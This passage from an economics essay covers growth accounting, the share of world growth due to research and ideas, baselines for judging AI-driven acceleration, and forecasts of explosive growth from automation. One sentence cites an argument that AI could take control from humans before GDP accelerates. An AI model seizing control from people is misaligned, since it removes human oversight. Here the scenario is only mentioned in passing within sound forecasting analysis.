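| More workers | 1.7 | Bosworth and Collins |
| Capital growing faster than output | 0.3 | Calculated from the same accounts |
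| Education | 0.5 | Calculated from the same accounts |
| TFP and the investment it induced | 1.4 | Calculated from the same accounts |
| – New ideas | 1.0 | Jones, for the United States |
| – – Direct effect of measured research | 0.1 to 0.5 | Sveikauskas and Comin, for the United States |
| – Everything else in TFP | 0.4 | Remainder: 1.4 – 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | The four main rows add up to 3.9 because of rounding |

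Jones's 1.0 point for ideas should be compared with the 1.4-point figure, because both include induced investment. The narrower TFP figure of 0.9 points leaves that investment out, so using it would make ideas appear to contribute more than the total that includes them. The remaining 0.4 points of the 1.4 cover better use of talent, followers' more efficient use of existing methods, and errors in the data.

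The estimates in the range for measured research treat induced investment differently. Sveikauskas's estimate of 0.14 percentage points excludes it, and including it would raise the estimate to about 0.2. Comin's upper limit of 0.3 to 0.5 points already includes it.

### Four rules of attribution

| What research gets credit for | Points a year | Share of growth | Growth without it | Doubling time without it |
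|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of measured research | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3% to 12% | 3.5% to 3.9% | 18 to 20 years |
| All new ideas | 1.0 | 25% | 3.0% | 23 years |
| All TFP growth and the investment it induced | 1.4 | 35% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Everything missing from a world without institutionalized research | Probably more than 1.4 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably over 27 years |

These doubling times treat the growth rates as yearly. Treating them as continuous would shorten each one by about four months.

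Counting only the direct effect of measured research gives an estimate of how much research spending by firms and governments added to growth. The official definition of research is narrow. In a 2003 version of his paper, Comin points out that it leaves out Henry Ford's work on mass production and better accounting and personnel practices. He also reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put research's contribution to TFP growth at 0.2 percentage points a year, well inside the range in the table.

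Comin rejects the social returns of 70% to 100% found in earlier studies. US nondefense research averaged 1.6% of GDP after the war, so those returns would imply that it contributed 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. He distrusts them partly because the effect of research almost disappears once a study controls for permanent differences between the firms or industries it compares. That test may be too severe, because research budgets change slowly and the control also removes much of the variation that could reveal a real effect.

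Comin's limit is also conditional, because he calls it an upper bound for the case in which innovators consider how their research changes the cost of later innovations. If we instead used the rough total from research budgets, about three-quarters of a percentage point including induced investment, research's share would be 19% and the doubling time without research would be 22 years.

Crediting research with all new ideas makes sense when asking how much long-run growth came from people looking for better ways to do things. The figure includes ordinary workers' improvements, which Jones's model credits to researchers. It is also based on the assumption that ideas raised output at the same rate everywhere. For countries behind the frontier, it includes the gains from keeping pace with the frontier, while other rows of the table cover catch-up growth.

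The 1.4 points for all TFP growth measure how much more slowly the world would have grown if productivity had stood still and investment had adjusted. Some of that lost growth would have nothing to do with research, but the figure is useful to a forecaster who cares about productivity as a whole, whatever its source.

How much investment to include is uncertain. In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), the economist Charles Hulten made a larger adjustment for the United States in 1948–66. Including the capital that TFP growth induced raises its rate from 1.42% to 2.67% a year and its share of US output growth from 34% to 64%. The same proportional increase would turn the world's 0.9 points into 1.7, and the doubling time without them would be about 30 years instead of 27. Hulten explains in a later survey that the size of the effect depends on how easily firms can substitute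 capital for labor and on whether new methods save more of one than the other. Using a single multiplier for 84 countries is therefore a simplification.

A world with no institutionalized research would differ in ways that growth accounting cannot measure. Vaccines and antibiotics kept alive many children who later joined the workforce, and new varieties of wheat and rice helped to feed them. Growth accounting counts their work as labor's contribution. If research had caused half of the growth in the number of workers (an invented figure), its contribution would be 0.85 points higher than the 1.4 already counted. Without research, world growth would then be 1.75% a year, and output would take 40 years to double.

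The loss could also be smaller, because independent inventors would have made some of the same discoveries later, and a smaller population would have had more land and equipment per worker. It also depends on how much research had already been done. If every laboratory had closed in 1960, the world would still have had penicillin and the transistor, and poorer countries could have spent decades adopting them. If research had never become a paid occupation, neither might have existed by 1960. The loss would probably exceed 1.4 points in the second case, but the accounts are not enough to prove it.

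### Why years cannot be divided up

If new ideas supplied 25% of growth, removing them would lengthen the doubling time of 17.7 years by almost six years. That is more than 25% of 17.7 years, which is about four and a half, because doubling time varies inversely with growth. Each percentage point of growth removed therefore adds more years than the one before.

The number of years attributed to each source of growth therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the 1.0 point for ideas raises the doubling time from 17.7 years to 23.4, and then removing the 1.7 points for workers raises it to 53.7. In the opposite order, removing the points for workers raises it to 30.5 years, and removing the point for ideas then raises it to 53.7. Ideas account for about six years in the first order and 23 in the second, although they contribute 1.0 point of growth in both.

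Calculating the doubling time without one component of growth is still useful if everything else stays the same. But it is a mistake to do this for each component and expect the differences to add up to the original 17.7 years.

### How the same gain gets counted twice

Capital is the easiest place to make this mistake. Bosworth and Collins's usual accounts give 1.0 point to capital per worker, and about half of that is investment that TFP growth induced. Someone who keeps the 1.0 point and also uses the larger TFP figure gets this total:

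```
Workers 1.7 + capital 1.0 + education 0.3 + TFP 1.4 = 4.4 points
```

The world grew by 4.0. Moving the induced investment to TFP means taking it out of capital, and recalculating education's contribution too.

The change can be large. Hulten reports that it raises TFP's share of output growth in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from about a third to nearly a half.

Research also overlaps with ordinary labor and capital. Scientists are part of the workforce and their laboratories are part of the capital stock, so the accounts already include what research cost. Hulten's survey concludes that research adds to TFP only to the extent that it earns society more than it earns the firms that paid for it. In the earlier example, research contributes 0.1 points at a private return of 20% and 0.4 at a social return of 80%, so about 0.3 points are in TFP and 0.1 is already in labor and capital.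 Subtracting the full 0.4 from TFP growth would leave too little for everything else.

Forecasters who include catch-up growth can overstate research's contribution by adding up countries' gains without weighting them by share of world output. Suppose the frontier and the followers each produce half of world output, and the frontier's research raises productivity by 1% a year in both. Research then adds 1.0 point to world growth, half a point from each group. A forecaster who counts the frontier's gain as a full point and adds half a point for research that spread abroad will get 1.5. Keller's estimate that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries can lead to the same error. It splits a country's growth by where the ideas came from, so the foreign share is already in the total.

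If the followers instead grow by 2% a year, with the second percentage point coming from catch-up, world growth rises by half a point. Whether to credit that half point to research is a separate decision, because catch-up usually needed reform as well as something to copy.

Catch-up cannot simply fill the table's gap of 0.4 points a year between all TFP growth (1.4 points) and the part due to ideas (1.0 point). Catch-up did add 0.4 to 0.5 points a year to world growth in 1950–2003, but the match is a coincidence. That figure measures output per person, so it also includes follower countries' added machinery and schooling and overlaps only in part with the 0.4 points left in TFP.

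Hulten showed that when productivity gains are added up across industries, the right weight for each industry is its sales divided by the economy's final output. Suppose a steelmaker sells its entire output, worth $60, to a carmaker whose cars sell for $100. The weights are then 60% for steel and 100% for cars. If the steelmaker becomes 1% more productive, the economy's final output rises by 0.6%, because the carmaker has more steel to use. The weights add up to more than 100% without double counting, because a gain in steel also raises the output of cars. Since the steel weight already includes the carmaker's benefit from the additional steel, adding that benefit separately would count it twice.

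Even when a table counts every gain once, the causes it lists are not independent. Jones estimates that population growth supplied 0.3 of the 1.0 point for ideas by providing more researchers. If the workforce had not grown, the world would have lost 2.0 points, made up of the 1.7 from workers and 0.3 from ideas, while a world without new ideas would have lost 1.0. These losses total 3.0 points, but the two rows total 2.7, because the 0.3 is included in both losses.

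### The same rules in 2011–19

The Conference Board estimates that the world economy grew 3.3% a year in 2011–19, a rate that doubles it every 21 years. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed only 0.1 percentage points of that growth, or 0.2 including the investment it induced, if capital has a weight of one half.

| What research gets credit for | Share, 1960–2000 | Share, 2011–19 | Doubling time without it, 2011–19 |
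|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of measured research, if still 0.1 to 0.5 points | 3% to 12% | 3% to 15% | 22 to 25 years |
| All new ideas, if still 1.0 point | 25% | 30% | 30 years |
| All TFP growth and the investment it induced | 35% | 6% | 23 years |

The last column cannot be right, because new ideas are supposed to be part of TFP, but the column shows them as five times as large as TFP. The older estimate for ideas does not apply here. In The Conference Board's accounts, US TFP also grew by only 0.1% a year in 2011–19. Doubling that to account for induced investment and subtracting Jones's 0.3 points for better allocation leaves slightly less than zero for ideas.

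Jones's model produces a very different estimate when it is based on the number of researchers. US research employment grew by 2.1% a year after 2003, which implies that ideas added 0.7 points a year to growth if γ is one third. For both results to hold, something else must have reduced world productivity by about half a point a year. Worse allocation of workers and capital or weak demand after the financial crisis could have done so. Or the difficulty of finding ideas may have increased faster than the model assumes. The accounts do not distinguish between these explanations.

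The accounts may also attribute too much growth to capital. The Conference Board attributes nearly all of the slowdown in output growth between 2000–07 and 2011–19 to TFP. *Global Productivity*, a World Bank study, finds that growth in output per worker slowed by half a percentage point between the years before the financial crisis and 2013–18, mostly because capital accumulation slowed. If TFP growth had fallen by only a quarter of a percentage point from The Conference Board's 0.8% for 2000–07, it would have been about 0.55% in the 2010s. Including induced investment at the earlier multiplier of 1.54, productivity would then account for about a quarter of world growth instead of 6%.

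## Choosing a baseline for judging acceleration by AI

Judging whether AI has sped up growth requires comparing actual growth with a baseline, the growth that would have happened without AI. Forecasters usually estimate this baseline from the past growth of world product, but they disagree about which period to use.

### Three yardsticks in common units

Robin Hanson's forecast is the most extreme. In his preferred fit, the CES combination, each growth mode doubled about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is about as large, as Hanson assumes, the doubling time would fall from the industrial mode's 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The range is narrow, but it comes from only three past jumps, and one of those is from animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to hunting societies. His other fit, the sum of exponentials, gives anything from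 under three weeks to four years.

Hanson also has a model of machine intelligence that predicts much slower growth than the CES forecast. According to a reader's comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, world growth in this model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, which doubles the economy every 18 months.

Under Paul Christiano's test, an AI takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Kokotajlo (2020) notes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that many people have adopted this definition. Suppose yearly growth goes from 4% to 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 128%. Output more than doubles in the four years before the 128% year, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3% for years, then jumps to 12%, 48% and 192%, output rises by only about 76% in the four years before the last jump, so the takeoff is fast. The test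 measures how suddenly growth rises, and nobody can apply it until growth is far above anything on record.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world growth will exceed 30% a year by 2100. His question follows from Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than now.

The last two columns of the table show how many times faster each pace is than a 15-year and a 23-year doubling.

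| Pace | Doubling time | Continuous rate | Yearly rate | Against 15 years | Against 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth, 2017–25 | 23 years | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.65 | 1 |
| Hanson's current norm | 15 years | 4.6% | 4.7% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 years | 17% | 19% | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| Davidson's threshold | 2.6 years | 26% | 30% | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 1 year | 69% | 100% | 15 | 23 |
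| Hanson's next mode, middle estimate | 2.1 weeks | 1,720% | 30-million-fold | 370 | 570 |

### What the starting figure does

The choice of baseline changes how big a break with the past Christiano's and Davidson's thresholds represent, but not the thresholds themselves, which are fixed rates of growth. A four-year doubling is 3.75 times as fast as Hanson's norm but nearly six times as fast as recent growth.

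Thresholds defined as multiples of current growth depend on the baseline. Ten times Hanson's norm is a doubling every 1.5 years, or 59% growth a year. Ten times the recent pace is a doubling every 2.3 years, or 35% a year. An economy growing at 40% a year would pass Cotra's test only if the recent pace is the baseline.

Hanson's forecast is even more sensitive to the present doubling time, which enters the calculation twice. If the industrial mode is slower than he estimates, the doubling time to be divided is longer, and the jump from farming to industry was smaller. With 15 years instead of 6.3, his method gives a next doubling time of 3 to 13 weeks. With 23 years, it gives 5 weeks to 7 months. The data support 6.3 years much less well than 15 or 23, so the forecast of a two-week doubling depends on the weakest estimate in his fit.

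A doubling time of 23 years is the better baseline for comparison with official statistics, because it comes from the same kind of data and includes no allowance for new goods.

### Is normal growth steady, accelerating or slowing?

Hanson expects the economy to grow at a constant rate within each growth mode. On that view, the normal pace is the current mode's rate, and only a new mode would change it permanently.

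The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had been accelerating throughout history. In his theory, more people have more ideas, which lead to better methods of producing food, and more food supports more people. Roodman reports that when Kremer fitted this theory to population estimates reaching back a million years, he found that the growth rate had risen slightly more than in proportion to population. Kremer also compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 B.C., as his theory predicts. But Davidson points out that geography could explain part of the ranking, because Eurasia, for example, seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

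A growth rate that keeps rising with size eventually becomes infinite. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date population would become infinite. By that date, population growth had fallen below 1% a year.

World output shows a similar pattern of acceleration followed by a pause. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 B.C., 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next interval had shrunk in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

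Davidson attributes the pause to a change in family size. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people with ideas. He thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth in income per person since then. Because population growth is slowing, he also expects economic growth to slow unless something like AI compensates.

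This explanation doesn't by itself account for why US growth per person stayed remarkably steady while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, as Roodman points out. A defender could answer that US growth depends on researchers in many countries, and that a rising share of people doing research made up for slower population growth.

Other forecasters put more weight on the slowdown since the 1960s. AI Impacts finds that growth over the last half-century has slowed instead of accelerating, and has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Roodman describes world growth of 2.5% a year or less later this century as a reasonable conventional forecast. At 2.5%, output would double in 28 years.

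### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

Roodman turned the idea of accelerating growth into a statistical model of world product since 10,000 B.C. In simplified form, it is:

```
Growth rate = s × (world product)^B + δ + random shocks
```

The number s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is. The symbol δ (delta) is usually negative and stands for depreciation, as when tools wear out and people forget skills. The random shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. A shock can have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly.

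The exponent B determines whether growth accelerates. If B is zero, a larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means that each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If one takes 10 years, the next takes 6.8 and the one after that 4.7. Any number of these doublings takes less than 32 years in total, which is why the model reaches infinity at a definite date.

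Economic theory gives a reason for B to be positive. Roodman imagines an economy that doubles its workers, machines and skills, and so doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, because every factory can use the same new ideas. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so the next round of growth is faster.

The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, and he takes the result as a sign that the model omits something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources or the time that new methods take to spread. When he added resources that economic activity depletes, a simulated boom turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

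The 2047 date also reveals what the model treats as normal growth today. Leaving out shocks and depreciation, the time remaining is:

```
Years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)
From 2019 to 2047:  1 / (0.55 × 6.5%) = 28 years
At 3% growth:       1 / (0.55 × 3.0%) = 61 years
```

The model's trend growth rate for an economy the size of 2019's is therefore about 6.5% a year, more than twice the actual rate. A forecaster who used this trend as the baseline would have to treat a rise from 3% to 6% as a partial return to normal, even if AI had caused all of it.

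Roodman's own checks also count against using the trend in this way. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated what would come next, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Similar tests put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile and every observation since 1990 near the low end. Random shocks should scatter the results evenly instead of producing a run of high values and then a run of low ones.

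The predicted date has also become later as data has been added. With data ending in 2000, the median was 2031. With the next 19 years of data, it was 16 years later, in 2047.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book, a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Other series are not independent checks, because Maddison and Roodman also use the atlas. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Maddison used it to fill gaps in his data and drew on it heavily for the years before 1500.

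Roodman tested for errors by multiplying or dividing his oldest figures by 2.7 and changing later ones by less. The median date for infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050, so the result depends little on the overall size of the ancient economy. The test does less to address Garfinkel's concern that the sources may give the wrong pattern of growth between one ancient date and the next.

Even accurate data would be hard to interpret. If the world economy had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown steadily at 2% a year afterward, it would have grown faster when it was larger. Roodman's equation would then give a positive B, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Garfinkel thinks that a one-time change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. He also argues that Kremer's theory probably exaggerates the role of new ideas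 in growth before modern times.

Evidence from England gives some support to both smooth acceleration and a one-time change. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, and then began to grow by about 2% per decade. Three and a half centuries without growth are hard to reconcile with smooth acceleration. But productivity began to rise long before the factories of the industrial revolution, so any one-time change must have been very gradual. England is also only one country, and the theory of acceleration concerns the whole world.

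Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepts that the population estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show acceleration. A 1.5-fold error in the figure for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. But he points out that slow growth in those centuries was one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, so discarding the data weakens both sides. He puts more weight on the years since 1500, when the data are better and growth clearly rose. He thinks a series of three constant growth rates fits those years badly and needs more adjustable numbers.

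Davidson notes, however, that the same rise between 1500 and 1900 is compatible with a single slow change. Those centuries were also unusual because maize and potatoes from the Americas allowed the rest of the world to feed more people. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems fair.

The dispute affects how likely another acceleration seems, because a further rise in growth is less surprising if growth has risen repeatedly than if it rose once for reasons peculiar to the industrial revolution. Davidson argues that even if it rose only once, a skeptic would have to explain why such a change could not happen again.

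This dispute matters much less for deciding whether AI has raised growth. Both sides agree that world growth has not accelerated for half a century, so the recent record is the better guide to how the economy would grow over the next decade without AI. That baseline should probably decline over time. If population growth fell from 0.8% to 0.3% a year, world growth would fall from 3.0% to 2.5% with no change in the growth of output per person. If world growth stayed at 3.0% instead, something would have added half a percentage point to it, even though the doubling time had not changed.

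### Five candidate baselines

The table compares world output with four other measures a forecaster could use, based on rates from the sources already discussed.

| Baseline | Recent pace | What it detects | What moves it without AI | How late it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3.0% a year in 2017–25 | More goods and services sold anywhere | Population, China, recessions | Very late, after AI has spread widely |
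| World output per person | About 2% a year | Growth beyond the rise in population | China, recessions, aging, where population grows | About as late as world output |
| Frontier output per hour | US: 2.2% in 2000–07, 0.8% in 2011–19 | More output from each hour of human work | Recessions, ordinary investment | Earlier, after firms at the frontier adopt AI |
| Frontier TFP | US: 0.1% a year in 2011–19 | Gains beyond the normal return on investment | Idle capacity, better allocation, measurement error | After adoption, and hard to see in a single year |
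| Research output | Publications: 3% to 5% a year | More discoveries, if the count is a good one | Funding, number of researchers, publishing habits | Earliest, perhaps years before productivity rises |

World output reacts late because a fast-growing part of the economy starts small. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every one to two years. At 10% of the economy, this sector adds at least five percentage points to growth, which would be obvious. It adds only about half a point when it is 1% of the economy, and estimates of world growth in 2025 moved by that much within eighteen months.

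Hanson's scenario for his next growth mode shows how little warning we might get from world output. He supposes that the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, from 4.7% to about 5.0%. That would look like an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in all of history and prehistory up to 2040.

A boom in one country can also go unnoticed in the world total. Suppose an economy with 15% of world output accelerates from 2% growth to 10%. World growth rises by 1.2 points, from 3.0% to 4.2%. That country would be growing faster than China did after 1978, but a forecaster who used a fifteen-year doubling time as the norm would still call world growth below normal. China makes up about a fifth of the world economy, so a change in its growth can mask a change elsewhere or be mistaken for a worldwide one. A slowdown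 of five points there would reduce world growth by one point.

World output per person removes population growth from the comparison. This is useful if AI systems do the work of additional people, because their output counts but they do not add to the population. But most of the other problems remain. For example, it still falls when population grows fastest in poor countries, and it changes as populations age and fewer people work.

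Output per hour at the frontier is better for detecting a change early in the official statistics, because it excludes catch-up in China and the direct effect of population growth. Kokotajlo, though skeptical of GDP measures in general, agrees that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output because it should accelerate first. But the choice of comparison period matters a lot. If growth in US output per hour rose from 0.8% to 2.2% a year, it would nearly triple but only return to its 2000–07 pace. Convincing evidence of something new would require several years of growth above 2.2%, or a direct link between the gains and the use of AI.

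TFP at the frontier comes closer to measuring better methods, but it can miss AI that firms buy as software or machines. Its normal growth rate may also fall over time. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that TFP usually rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 each year, its growth rate is 1% at first but only 0.67% after 50 years. Against that baseline, steady 1% growth would be an acceleration. Over ten years, however, the growth rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to matter for a short test.

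If AI speeds up discovery, research output should rise first. After increases in US government research budgets, patents rose before productivity did. But counts of papers or patents are easy to inflate, especially with software that can write them, so they could double without any increase in useful results. Measures of what research achieves, such as crop yields or the performance of computer chips, are harder to inflate, but each covers only one field.

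### Why keep world output at all?

World output is the broadest of the five measures. AI might have its largest effects in a country or industry that nobody was watching, and a measure limited to US productivity or scientific papers could miss them. World output would eventually include them, as long as somebody sold the results.

World output is also hard to game, because doubling it requires a vast increase in the things people buy. By contrast, a company can choose a test on which its AI does well, and a university can publish more papers. Governments sometimes exaggerate their growth, but even if China did so, the world total would change only slightly.

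Of the five, only world output and world output per person have estimates reaching back thousands of years, so anyone asking whether AI will matter as much as farming or industry did has to use one of them. World output is the better choice because until about 1800 growth mostly meant more people and not higher incomes. Roodman chose it over population because he considers it a better sign of an economy's capacity to innovate. The oldest figures are little more than population estimates, so the comparison is rough, but a rise in growth to 30% a year would stand out despite large errors in the ancient data.

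Critics reply that powerful AI need not produce fast growth in output. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine. GDP could then grow slowly even with very capable AI. Kokotajlo argues that AI could even take control from humans before GDP accelerates.

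Both objections are good reasons not to use world output to measure what AI can do or how dangerous it is, but they are weaker reasons not to use it to measure economic growth. If regulation keeps AI out of most industries, AI has not transformed the economy, and slow growth in world output reflects that accurately. World output is therefore best for judging the size of an acceleration already under way, while frontier output per hour is better for detecting its start. Forecasters should compare either measure with its own past. Comparing US productivity growth of 2% with the 4.7% norm for world output growth would make a strong year for US productivity look weak.

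## Testing for AI acceleration, component by component

AI could raise each component of past growth, but at different speeds, and the effects would appear in different parts of the accounts. The past contributions in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some growth twice.

| Component | What AI could do | Past contribution, in points a year | Where the effect would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
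| Workers | Do people's jobs with systems that firms can copy | 1.7 in 1960–2000 | Mostly capital, because firms buy chips and software |
| Investment | Attract spending on data centers, power stations and robots | 0.3 to 1.0 in 1960–2000 | Capital |
| Adoption by followers | Help firms in poorer countries to use existing methods | 0.4 to 0.5 in 1950–2003 | Capital and TFP in follower economies |
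| Frontier research | Make discoveries faster | Up to 1.0 since the 1950s | TFP, after a delay |

Copied workers could have the largest effect. If AI systems added the equivalent of 5% to the workforce every year, and labor's weight were 0.65, annual output growth would be about 3.3 percentage points higher at first and 5 points higher once investment in other equipment caught up. Hours worked would not rise, so a forecaster looking for the change in labor's contribution would miss it.

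Investment alone adds much less to growth. If the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output, investing another 1% of GDP makes it grow 0.4 percentage points faster. At a capital weight of 0.35, that adds 0.14 points to output growth. Computer chips wear out sooner than buildings, so they have to earn more per dollar and get more weight in the accounts. But their owners also have to replace them every few years.

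Faster adoption would raise growth in follower economies while they remained behind the frontier. In the earlier catch-up equation, a follower with a quarter of the frontier's income grows by 5.5% a year. Increasing the speed of catch-up, b, from 2.5% to 3.5% would raise its growth to 6.9%. If such countries produced half of world output, world growth would rise by 0.7 percentage points, then fall back as they approached the frontier.

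### A tenfold rise in research effort

If a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, a tenfold rise eventually makes the stock about 2.2 times (the cube root of ten) as large as it would otherwise have been. AI could supply the extra effort by doing researchers' work. The full effect can take decades to appear.

An expression that Jones derives for the stock of ideas gives the path after a sudden tenfold jump:

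```
Ideas relative to old path = [10^λ – (10^λ – 1) × exp(–β × g* × t)]^(1/β)
```

Here t is the number of years since the jump, and g* is the steady growth rate of ideas, which Jones takes to be 1% a year. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The two columns below use different values of λ and β that imply the same long-run gain.

| Years after the jump | No duplication (λ = 1, β = 3) | Much duplication (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) |
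|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 times | 1.10 times |
| 10 | 1.49 times | 1.19 times |
| 20 | 1.72 times | 1.35 times |
| 50 | 2.00 times | 1.66 times |
| 100 | 2.12 times | 1.93 times |
| Eventually | 2.15 times | 2.15 times |

In the first decade, the jump adds 4.0 percentage points a year to the growth of ideas without duplication and 1.8 points with it. That boost would be very large at the frontier, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year, but it would be temporary. By the fifth decade, the jump adds 0.3 points a year without duplication and 0.5 points with it.

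The calculation also overstates AI's effect on growth because it assumes that research effort rises tenfold overnight and that firms use new ideas immediately. If the same rise took 20 years, ideas would be only 36% above their old path after those 20 years, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Firms would then need time to use the ideas. After increases in US government research budgets, the full gain in productivity took about 15 years to appear.

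Jones's half-life formula shows how quickly such a boost fades. It gives the number of years for the growth of ideas to fall halfway from its starting rate, g₀, to its steady rate:

```
Half-life = ln[(g₀ + g*) / g₀] / (β × g*)
```

| β | Half-life if ideas start at 2% growth | Half-life if ideas start at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
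| 3 (whole economy) | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

A larger boost fades sooner because the easier ideas run out faster. After the tenfold jump without duplication, growth starts at 10% a year and takes three years to fall to 5.5%. With duplication, it starts at 3.2% and takes 18 years to fall to 2.1%. The value of β matters even more. If ideas across the economy got harder to find as slowly as ideas for improving chips do, a rise in research effort could keep growth high for a century.

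### Why automating all labor matters more than automating research

A permanent rise in growth requires research effort to keep growing faster, and automating research does not guarantee that. Jones works out a case in which machines do a share α of research tasks, weighted by importance, but people still produce all other goods, including the machines. Here α is not capital's share of the whole economy. The long-run growth of ideas is then:

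```
Growth of ideas = population growth / (β – α)
```

With population growth of 1% a year, the formula gives these rates:

| Share of research tasks automated | β = 3 | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| Half | 0.40% | 6% |
| Two thirds | 0.43% | No limit |
| All | 0.50% | No limit |

If β is 3, Jones's estimate for the whole economy, even fully automating research raises long-run growth by less than 0.2 percentage points, because research machines can multiply only as fast as the economy that builds them, and people still limit that economy. At the lower β, each round of discoveries lets the economy build enough new research machines to make the next round faster, so growth accelerates without limit.

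That result assumes that the supply of research machines grows only as fast as output. If computing power for research grew much faster than the economy, the boost would last longer. With the usual γ of one third, research effort that rose tenfold every five years would support idea growth of about 15% a year. Laboratories would have to keep up that pace, including in any experiments and construction that software cannot speed up.

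Automating the rest of the economy means the number of human workers no longer limits output. Today, doubling the world's capital with the same workforce raises output by about 27%, assuming a capital weight of 0.35. If AI systems and robots did all the work, doubling them along with other capital would double output. Half of the larger output could then go into more machines and AI workers, and this could repeat without waiting for population growth.

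Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that new ideas make this process accelerate. Suppose 1% more capital, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68%. The extra output also pays for research, and they use an estimate that 1% more research input eventually raises productivity by 0.32%. The two effects add up to more than 1%, so each doubling of the economy comes sooner than the last. The research estimate is close to Jones's γ of one third. When ideas respond this modestly to research, growth becomes explosive if machines can replace workers everywhere, but not if they replace only researchers.

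Rapid growth is possible in their analysis even without new ideas. They consider an economy that invests part of its output in AI workers, each costing c dollars in hardware and electricity. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

```
c ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000
```

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that value, an economy that invested 20% of its output would pass the test. But at the high end of estimates for the brain, c is ten times as large, and the economy would have to invest all of its output. They expect falling hardware prices to help, since prices that halve every 2.5 years fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots, which physical work would also require.

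### Four forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives the lowest of the main forecasts. Using Hulten's weighting rule, he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, savings of 13% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy would raise productivity by about 0.65%. He estimates a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the total rise in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6%, allowing for additional investment.

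Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% could be too high because early studies measured savings on tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs to the formula and got an increase of 0.7 points a year over the decade, roughly ten times as much. Economists who agree on the method can therefore get very different results depending on which tasks and savings they choose.

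Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens as AI handles ever more complex tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all human work. If there is a limit to how complex work gets, AI eventually does everything and wages collapse. This takes 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario (Korinek 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*). If enough harder tasks always remain for people, output and wages keep rising at about the pace advanced countries have known for a century. Every scenario assumes a path for how fast AI improves, so the difference in results comes from the assumption about the remaining tasks.

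Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to base that assumption on history. They list essential tasks in several US industries and estimate when firms automated them. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth.

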